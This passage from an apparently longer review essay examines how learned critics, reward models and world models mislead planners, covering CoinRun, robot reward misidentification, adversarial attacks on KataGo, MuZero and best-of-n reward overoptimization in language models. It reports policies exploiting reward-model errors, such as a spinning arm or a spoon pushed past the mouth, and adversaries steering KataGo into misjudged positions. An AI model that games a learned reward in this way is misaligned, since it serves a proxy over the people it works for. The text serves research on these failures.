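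Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured policies, and a critic may need a different amount of variety in its training levels. Critics usually learn by minimizing squared error, so one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. A critic that confuses the wall with the coin makes large errors in levels where the two are in different places, so even if those levels are rare, they may correct a critic sooner than they correct a policy. But a critic with enough capacity could memorize the rare levels and keep relying on the wall everywhere else.

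Developers may not be able to compute rewards in the levels that would separate the goal from the proxy. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to solve this problem with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They gave it runs of a partly trained maze agent, and in 80 per cent of queries its output identified the agent's failure to distinguish the cheese from the cheese's location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, used the language model to judge 1,800 pairs of runs, and fitted a reward model to the judgements. Finally, they continued training the agent in the original mazes, using the reward model instead of the true reward.

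This improved the agent's results on new mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and made no difference for three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were then the same behaviour, and even a perfect reward model would have had nothing to correct.

### Reward models trained on preferences

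A reward model can itself also learn a proxy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to judge which of two runs was better. They fitted a reward model to about 52,000 such comparisons, then trained one policy on its output and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

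| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on true reward | Success rate, trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

In the reaching task, the failed policy folded up the arm and spun it fast instead of reaching for the target. The reward model gave this policy an average score of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4, whereas their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. The failed policy had learned behaviour that the reward model scored very highly, so poor training of the policies does not explain the low success rates.

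The feeding task shows how such an error can arise. In most training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Suppose the reward for position is minus the distance in centimetres. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth should score −10, a spoon at the mouth 0, and a spoon 10 cm past the mouth −10. With the signed distance, the spoon past the mouth scores +10. The two formulas give the same reward on every run that stays in front of the face, so comparing those runs can't distinguish the formulas. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

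In their main test, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model many comparisons and all the information needed to work out the true reward. They also found that irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward doesn't depend on the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the policy improved almost steadily as they removed these from the reward model's input. But a designer can do this only if they know in advance which inputs matter. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to the quality of the policy, because some reward models with over 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad policies. However, they chose tasks in which the problem occurs, so their results don't show how common it is.

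Inspecting a reward model may reveal a proxy before a policy exploits it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied attribution methods to learned rewards and found that the rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. But the methods often picked out irrelevant changes in the reward model's output. As with the CoinRun critic, changing one feature at a time and measuring the output is a more reliable test, though a developer has to think of the right feature to change.

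These experiments are closer to planning than the CoinRun experiment is, because the learned estimate was itself the objective. Training ran for a million iterations in search of high-scoring behaviour. A planner with the same reward model could also find the spinning arm, if its search generated that plan and its model of the arm predicted the motion correctly. A planner that considered only plans close to the training runs might never find it.

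### Testing a critic as an objective

None of these experiments tests a planner that chooses actions using a critic known to have learned a proxy. The CoinRun agent would be a good subject, because its critic's error is already known and the game's program could serve as a perfect simulator. An experiment could keep the critic fixed and vary the search depth and the source of the rewards.

For example, suppose a coin lies 20 steps away, the discount factor is 0.999 and the critic values the places the character could reach by running right at 8. A planner that simulates 30 steps with exact rewards scores the coin at about 9.8 and running right at about 7.8, so it should collect the coin. If it simulates only 10 steps, its search doesn't reach the coin. The critic's estimate doesn't depend on coins, so the planner should run right and stop at the wall. If the rewards come from a reward model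 trained on the same levels, that model may also have learned to respond to the wall, and then a deeper search might not help.

The result would still come from a simple game in which the experimenters knew the proxy beforehand. In the CoinRun and maze experiments, they could test for the wall or the corner because they had made it coincide with the reward. A critic trained on a messier task could respond to many features, each of which predicts reward only part of the time, and developers would have to identify those features before they could test for them.

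## Game-playing programs that search with a learned evaluation

Unlike the CoinRun experiment, Go programs provide a planner that acts on a critic with a known error. They pick each move by searching with a learned value estimate, and researchers have found positions that an amateur can judge but these estimates get badly wrong. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who holds more of the board at the end wins.

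### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero's search builds a tree of possible continuations and adds one position to it per simulation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the procedure for programs of this kind. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree. When it is the program's turn, the search follows the move with the highest

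selection score = Q + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move. P is the probability the network's policy output assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have gone beyond the current position, n is the number that went through this move, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the second term and follows the move with the lowest total.

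When the line reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the search adds it and gives it a value. If the game has ended at that position, the value is the true result under the rules. Otherwise, it is the network's estimate. The search then averages this value into the value of every position along the line.

Suppose a search has run nine simulations, eight through move A and one through move B. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and α is 1. Move A has an average of 0.30 and a probability of 0.6, so its selection score is 0.30 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.50. Move B has an average of 0.20 and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.20 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.65, and the search follows B. It adds an unexplored reply by the opponent, and the network values the resulting position at −0.40, which lowers B's average to −0.10. In the next simulation A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.22, so the search returns to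 A. This is how search can "challenge the network's first impression", as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) puts it.

If the opponent's reply had ended the game, the search would have used the true result, −1, and B's average would have fallen to −0.40. The average would still include the network's earlier estimate of 0.20, and the search would have to reach the finished game several times to outweigh it. After nine such visits, B's average would be −0.88.

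When the simulations run out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. It visits moves with high averages more often, so this is close to picking the move with the highest average.

Early in a game, almost none of these values come from the rules. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, estimate that a Go game lasts about 300 moves, with about 150 legal moves per position. If a search considered only two moves at each turn, a million simulations would cover every line to a depth of about 19 moves. At move 10, the normal end of the game is about 290 moves away. A game also ends when both players pass in a row, so a search that considers passing can find an exact result two moves ahead.

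Exact results affect the network mainly through training, as targets for its value estimates. The policy output instead learns from the search's distribution of visits, as *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) explains. All the positions in a 300-move game share one result, though each has its own visit counts. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this scarcity of independent results can slow the training of the value estimate, and that search improves play only if the estimates are accurate enough.

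### How much strength comes from search

Defenders of the reinforcement argument point out that AlphaZero plays well with its search switched off, while opponents point to the strength that search adds. Published ratings support both points. AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had an Elo rating of 3,055 using only its network. Wang and colleagues also cite a rating of about 4,500 with search, for a version trained for three days. These may be two different networks. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should win about ten games for each one it loses. Taken at face value, the gap between these ratings means that the program without search would win about one game in 4,100.

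Wang and colleagues made their own rating estimates for KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. The highest-rated human player was rated 3,845 on the same scale.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 2,738 |
| 8 | 3,063 |
| 512 | 4,500 |

The estimates are based on a chain of matches between programs, so the exact figures are uncertain. By these estimates, KataGo's network alone plays about as well as a weak professional, and with search it plays far better than any human.

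However, the ratings don't measure how much the program relies on exact reward. In the middle of a game, a search with 512 simulations gets nearly all its values from the network. It plays better than the network alone because it uses the network to evaluate later positions, which are often easier to judge, and compares the results. So a program can get most of its strength from search and still be maximizing a learned estimate.

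A program can play optimally even when some of its value estimates are badly wrong. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero's value estimates with the correct values for every legal position of a game. The program played optimally with search and considerably worse without it. Yet it estimated some won positions as losses and some lost positions as wins. One cluster of these errors was close to the largest possible size; an estimate of −0.9 for a won position would fall in it.

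### The encircled group

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

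To win, the adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring, in some games by capturing a few of the surrounding stones. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

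The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout and got the following results:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million simulations, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, and in more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about novice level. It beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo's network misjudges.

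People can also use this attack. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on that server, without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since repeated the attack against several other programs.

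Opponents of the reinforcement argument often point out that Go programs will give up points to make a win safer. In these games, KataGo usually had a large early lead over the adversary, and a move to protect the ring would have been such a trade. KataGo didn't make it because its estimate already rated the win as nearly certain. A program gives up points for safety only when its estimate reflects a danger.

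### Errors that search corrects quickly or slowly

The same team's first adversary exploited another error, but a little search stopped it. KataGo's network sometimes passed when it held most of the board but a few enemy stones were scattered across its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules in use, area that touches enemy stones doesn't count, so KataGo lost. In a sample of 250 games played without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, but it won only 1.2 per cent of the games.

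Lan and colleagues object that players would normally remove those scattered stones before counting, so KataGo had really won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo's training included these rules and that they had configured the program to use them.

This adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against the network alone, but only 15 per cent when KataGo used eight simulations. A second version, which modelled KataGo's search exactly, won 88 per cent at eight simulations and 8 per cent at sixteen. KataGo probably recovered so quickly because the shortcut in the rules put the exact result two passes away, within reach of even a tiny search.

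The capture of a ring is several moves away, and the game goes on after it, so the search can detect the danger only through the network's estimates for later positions. Wang and colleagues measured how much search that takes. Their expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations per move and identified the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more simulations in those positions.

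| Simulations | Positions (of 10) where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

More search clearly helps, but these games came from an early version of the adversary that had trained only against fairly shallow searches. After it trained further against deeper ones, the average distance from KataGo's decisive mistake to the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The team then gave KataGo a billion simulations on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

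With 150 legal moves per position, a billion simulations cover only about one in 256 million of the possible eight-move sequences. A network that rates every continuation as a near-certain win doesn't direct the search to the one that loses.

The network's design allows better estimates. In the games that ended with two passes, the adversary's network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6 per cent just before the end, and the adversary won 98.8 per cent of them. The adversary's network had seen such positions in training, while KataGo had learned from games against itself, in which they hardly ever came up.

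### Positions with meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for errors without building an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning, mostly inside territory that one side already held. They used a much stronger search to check that the stones were harmless. The attack succeeded in a game if at least one altered position made KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning wrong by 50 percentage points or more, or made it choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by that much. The table gives the results for 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself.

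| KataGo's simulations | Games with a wrong estimate | Games with a wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

A very small search could make the program more vulnerable to the attack than no search at all. With a single added stone, the attack produced a wrong move in 84 per cent of games against the network alone, in all games against a search with five simulations, and in 21 per cent against a search with 50.

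Part of the cause was that the network relied heavily on which move came last. When Lan and colleagues averaged its policy over two versions of the same position that differed in the order of the latest moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the network's choice of move fell from 84 to 58 per cent. In normal play the last move is a good clue to where the next one matters, but a pointless stone breaks that connection, just as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

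These positions are artificial. Wang and colleagues point out that the record of moves implies KataGo has just played a pointless stone, and that an opponent who could force it to do that would have easier ways to win. The experiment therefore shows that the errors are common near ordinary positions, but not that KataGo would often lose games because of them.

Opponents of the reinforcement argument reply that programs without search are even more vulnerable to such attacks. The figures mostly support them. Both of Wang and colleagues' adversaries did best against the network alone, and so did Lan and colleagues' attacks, except at very small budgets. This is a good reason to use search, but it doesn't show that a program with search pursues the true result in the positions where it still loses.

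### Training against the attacks

If the error comes from missing data, developers can add the data. KataGo's developers did this from December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved program.

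They also tested two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the old type might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings.

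| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Not a ring: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
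| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one newly trained adversary. Some attacks weakened as KataGo searched more; the long ring, for example, won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations. The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the practice games are a more likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents that share its blind spots has little chance to discover them.

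To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo's network apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule that any surrounded group can die. Its developers had fixed the estimate for the positions they had thought of, and the next adversary found similar positions where it was still wrong. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

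### A mistaken belief that the program acts on

KataGo's error about rings is a mistaken belief rather than a preference for rings, according to the test of supplying exact reward while keeping the network fixed. When the search reaches positions that reveal the danger, the averages move toward the true result and the program often changes its move.

However, the test describes what the program would do with information it usually lacks. At any search budget KataGo could use in a real game, it follows the estimate and loses. Knowing which moves the network rates highly would therefore help more in predicting KataGo's next move against the adversary than knowing which move wins.

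The two descriptions also have different practical implications. If the estimate is a belief, developers can improve the program's choices by letting it search more, and in Go this works up to a point. An opponent that benefits from the program's error can respond by creating positions where the program must search deeper to discover it, as the adversary did. More search might help more in a task without an opponent, since nobody would be trying to keep the planner's errors beyond the reach of its search. But the planner would still favour plans that it overrates, because it maximizes its own estimate.

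### When the planner's reward is also learned

KataGo's search can use the rules of the game, but MuZero's search has no access to them and scores plans using only a network's outputs. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes three learned functions. The first turns the current observation into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The third takes an internal state and predicts its value and the probabilities of the next actions.

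Training follows the actions MuZero chose over several steps of a recorded run and adjusts the network's parameters so that each predicted reward matches the real one, each predicted policy matches the search's visit counts, and each predicted value matches a target. This target uses a form of bootstrapping. In He and colleagues' account, it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the value that MuZero's own search gave to the state after them.

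This training does not require the internal states to resemble the game. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes the idea and names MuZero as an instance. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates, where an update is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that such a model can omit details irrelevant to the task, which classical methods may needlessly model.

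Suppose a robot's next action brings a reward of 1 and takes it to a kitchen with a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct update is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that omits the colour of the kitchen walls also gives 5.5. So does a model that predicts a garage instead, if the value function also gives the garage 5. If another value function gives the kitchen 5 but the garage 2, the model that predicts a garage gives 2.8 and is no longer equivalent to the correct one.

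The set of policies matters in the same way. According to He and colleagues, planning with a model is guaranteed to be optimal if the model is value equivalent for every policy that picks one definite action in each state. MuZero's training data cover only the policies it has followed, so models that fit those data equally well can predict different values for a plan MuZero has never tried, as with the two critics that agreed on every plate in training.

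### MuZero on unfamiliar plans

He and colleagues measured that disagreement in three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of the first two and 20 on the third. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

The model's predictions for MuZero's own behaviour were nearly perfect one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps. Across every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training were also badly wrong about the better policies that the same program learned later. A search in such a model can't reliably find the better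 policy, because the model doesn't predict that it is better.

The next experiment tested planning. To isolate the model's effect, they removed the value estimate and instead scored each new position by playing random actions inside the model. They ran the search both with MuZero's learned policy guiding it and with a policy that gave every action the same probability. For comparison, they ran the same searches in the real game's simulator.

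Without guidance from the learned policy, the search in the learned model had some success in the pole task, though much less than in the real simulator, and failed completely in the other two. With guidance it did better and, given enough simulations, beat the learned policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but never in Breakout. Deeper in the search tree, the learned policy saved time and also kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that guided searches encountered smaller prediction errors than unguided ones.

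In MuZero, the network's habits protect the search from the model's errors, which reverses the picture of a search that corrects those habits. The program's behaviour therefore depends on a learned policy as well as a score, and the original reinforcement argument applies to that policy. Staying near past behaviour also limits the planner's ability to find something better, which is the reason for planning.

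The runs in the real simulator nearly test what happens when the planner is given exact reward. They used the same trained policy and search procedure and changed only the source of the predicted states and rewards. The search found better plans with the simulator, so the procedure itself was not biased toward the plans it had picked before.

These results are limited because the three tasks are small and involve no chance, and because the planning experiment did not use MuZero's value estimate. When planning did use it, MuZero performed substantially better than its policy alone throughout training. He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which planning at decision time added little in most tasks once training was over, and suggest that the policy may already have been about as good as it could get. They warn against extending their conclusions to other kinds of learned model, such as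 those that also learn to predict images.

### Accurate models that rank plans wrongly

Training reduces a learned model's prediction error, but a planner uses the model to rank plans. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. Suppose three plans have true returns of 10, 9 and 2. One model predicts 9.4, 9.6 and 2, for an average error of 0.4. Another predicts 13, 12 and 5, for an average error of 3. Although the first model is much more accurate on average, a planner that uses it picks the second-best plan, while a planner that uses the second model picks the best.

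Value equivalence narrows the gap because it trains the model on rewards and values instead of on every detail of an image. A gap remains because MuZero's training still adds up errors over recorded runs and doesn't measure whether the search produces a good plan. *AlphaZeroES* (2024) reports that training an AlphaZero-style program directly for a high score outperformed training it to minimize the usual planning errors. With direct training, an error in the network matters only if it changes the whole program's result.

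An agent can also exploit a learned simulator much as the adversary exploited KataGo, but without an opponent. Suppose a model of the landing task was trained without examples of the craft firing two engines at once, and wrongly predicts that this makes it hover without using fuel. A planner that searches for the highest predicted return will find this plan if its search tries that combination. The planner has the right objective in the sense that its code adds up predicted rewards for landing, but the plan works only in the model, and the craft crashes in the real game.

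An agent like Dreamer has the same problem during training, because its actor practises in a learned simulation. If the actor learns the two-engine trick there, it will try the trick in the real task and crash. The crash then becomes part of the model's training data, so further training can remove the error, whereas a planner with a fixed model repeats the trick every time.

The direction of planning can also matter. He and colleagues describe a proposal to plan backward, in which a model guesses which earlier states could have led to the present one and the agent updates their values. If the model is wrong, the update changes the value of a state that doesn't exist, which does little harm. When an agent plans forward from a real state, the same kind of error gives that state a value based on a future that can't happen, and the agent acts on that value the next time it reaches the state.

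## Language models searched against a learned reward model

A language model becomes part of a planner when ordinary code generates several answers with it and uses a separate score to choose between them. In the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the program runs the model n times on the same question, with enough randomness that the answers differ. It then scores each answer with a reward model and returns the one that scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as searching for a high-reward output among those the language model is likely to write.

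Suppose a tenant asks for help with a letter about a broken boiler. The program samples four letters, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 3.4, 2.9 and 5.0. The fourth scores highest because it is detailed and confident, but it cites a law that doesn't exist. The program still returns it because its code compares only the scores.

Best-of-n follows the outcome rule because the reward model's parameters stay fixed while it scores the answers. But the reward model in this example receives only the text of each letter, much as the diamond robot's estimator received only camera images, so an incorrect letter that looks right can score as highly as a correct one.

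The language model determines which answers the program can choose from, and n determines how hard the program selects. Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model's ordinary ones, for which best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Beyond the first few answers, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

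### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as n grows. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90 per cent of those labels. They then chose answers with a small model and scored them with the gold model.

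As n grew, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score fitted this formula:

gold score = d · (α − β · d), where d = √KL

The gold score is measured relative to the average for the model's ordinary answers. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection lowers it. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β).

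For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, when the program compares about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers it is 1.16, and according to the formula it would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n can therefore go well past its peak before it does much harm. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

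If the reward model's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, as in the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the gold score would always rise with the small model's score instead of falling. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because strong selection finds answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This is misgeneralization, as with the spoon that moved past the mouth. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

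They also trained language models with PPO on the same reward models. The relation between the two scores was similar, so the decline is not specific to best-of-n, although PPO moved the model further from its starting point for the same gain and reached a somewhat higher peak. Selection helped a 6-billion-parameter language model less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

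Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. It may share errors with the smaller models, which have the same architecture, and its score would not show those errors. The gold score also doesn't capture cases where people prefer an answer that only appears to meet their wishes.

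### How much more data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more comparisons can raise the peak. They studied a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and keep the divergence within K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

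σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The bound holds for any method of choosing, because in this model the comparisons contain no information about answers they don't include.

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 600 comparisons, the logarithm is about 2.6 and the gain can't exceed 2.3. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 2.6 at about 34 answers, so the data can't support a higher ceiling for stronger selection. With 500 times as many comparisons (300,000), the ceiling less than doubles, to 4.2, and best-of-n reaches the limit at about 16,000 answers.

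In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold model and was used to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The experiments compared up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. As the training data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold score rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40 per cent over that range.

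This pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log M fitted nearly as well, so those results don't establish the exact curve. They rule out growth close to proportional to M, because a straight line in M explained 57 per cent of the variation for that model, compared with 99 per cent for the square-root-of-log formula. With more data of the same kind, a program can select harder before the score becomes misleading, but each further improvement requires far more data than the last.

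Selection can still be very useful before the peak. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to score candidate answers on three benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raised success from 23.5 to 33.0 per cent on software repairs in SWE-Bench Lite. It also raised success from 71.5 to 90.0 per cent on problems from one mathematics competition and from 52.0 to 73.3 per cent on problems from another.

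### Scoring partial solutions

Best-of-n waits until every answer is complete. Guided search scores unfinished answers and spends its remaining effort on the best ones. Beam search, a common version, works on a mathematics problem as follows:

1. The language model writes K possible first steps.
2. A learned scorer rates each one, and the program keeps the best b.
3. The language model writes K/b continuations of each, which gives K partial solutions again.
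4. The program repeats the last two steps until the b solutions it has kept are complete.

With K = 64 and b = 8, for instance, the program discards 56 of 64 partial solutions at every step.

Two kinds of scorer are common. A value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, so it is a critic in the sense used so far. A process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies these step probabilities to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so longer solutions score lower unless their steps have higher estimated probabilities.

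Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained what they called a process reward model by completing each partial solution many times and recording how often the result was correct. As they point out, it predicts the future success of the language model that wrote the completions, so it is a value estimate despite its name.

They chose this method after first training a scorer on a public set of human judgements about individual steps. Even best-of-n easily exploited that scorer's errors, probably because GPT-4 had written the solutions in the set, whereas the search used solutions from Google's PaLM 2. A scorer can therefore fail when a different language model writes the candidates, even if the problems are of the same kind.

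Snell and colleagues found that the best method depended on the problem's difficulty. Having the model revise one answer repeatedly could work better on easy problems, while drawing independent answers or searching through partial solutions could work better on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the performance of best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation. On problems the small model could sometimes solve, the extra computation could make it outperform a model 14 times larger. Extra search helped very little on the hardest problems.

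Guided search can also choose an agent's actions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a program scored several candidate actions at each step of a task. Increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised the success rate on two agent benchmarks, from 48.7 to 55.7 per cent on TauBench and from 49.8 to 54.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench.

### Where guided search falls behind plain sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

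With one solution per problem, guided search was clearly ahead. On MATH, plain sampling overtook search with a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model started more than 20 points ahead but was behind at 16 solutions. The table shows the coverage of guided search minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points, for one of the language models, DeepSeekMath, on MATH.

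| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches with a value model, the language model had written valid partial solutions at every step, but at some step the value model ranked all the valid ones too low and the program discarded them. These failures were most common where few partial solutions were valid.

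Such errors accumulate. Suppose the program keeps at least one valid partial solution 95 per cent of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. A valid solution then survives ten steps only 60 per cent of the time. Plain sampling discards no partial solutions, so each additional sample is another chance to be right.

However, coverage favours plain sampling because it doesn't measure whether a user can find the correct solution among the 32. If a learned scorer picks the solution, its errors can still affect the final choice. The comparison is most relevant to tasks such as formal proof, where a program can check every solution exactly. Yu and colleagues also didn't test whether a larger scorer or more training data would remove the problem.

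The program relied less on the scorer when it chose partial solutions at random, with better chances for higher scores. It then kept a valid one more often, by up to 11.8 percentage points. Another method completed each partial solution once and took a weighted average of the scores of the complete and partial versions. This worked best when the partial version's score had no weight, with a gain of up to 6.0 points. The scorer was apparently more reliable on complete solutions than on partial ones.

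Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to predict how wide a search should be. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates rises with their number, so the largest useful number of candidates is about

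1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

This gives fewer than three candidates when the gap equals the typical error, and 91 when the gap is three times the typical error. Making a scorer somewhat more accurate can therefore help much more than widening the search.

The experiment tested two scorers with three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. One scorer was the language model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its text. The other was a trained process reward model. At a width of four, the program kept four partial solutions and extended each in four ways. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with writing a single solution.

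| Language model | Model's own confidence | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen | About 0 | +3.4 |

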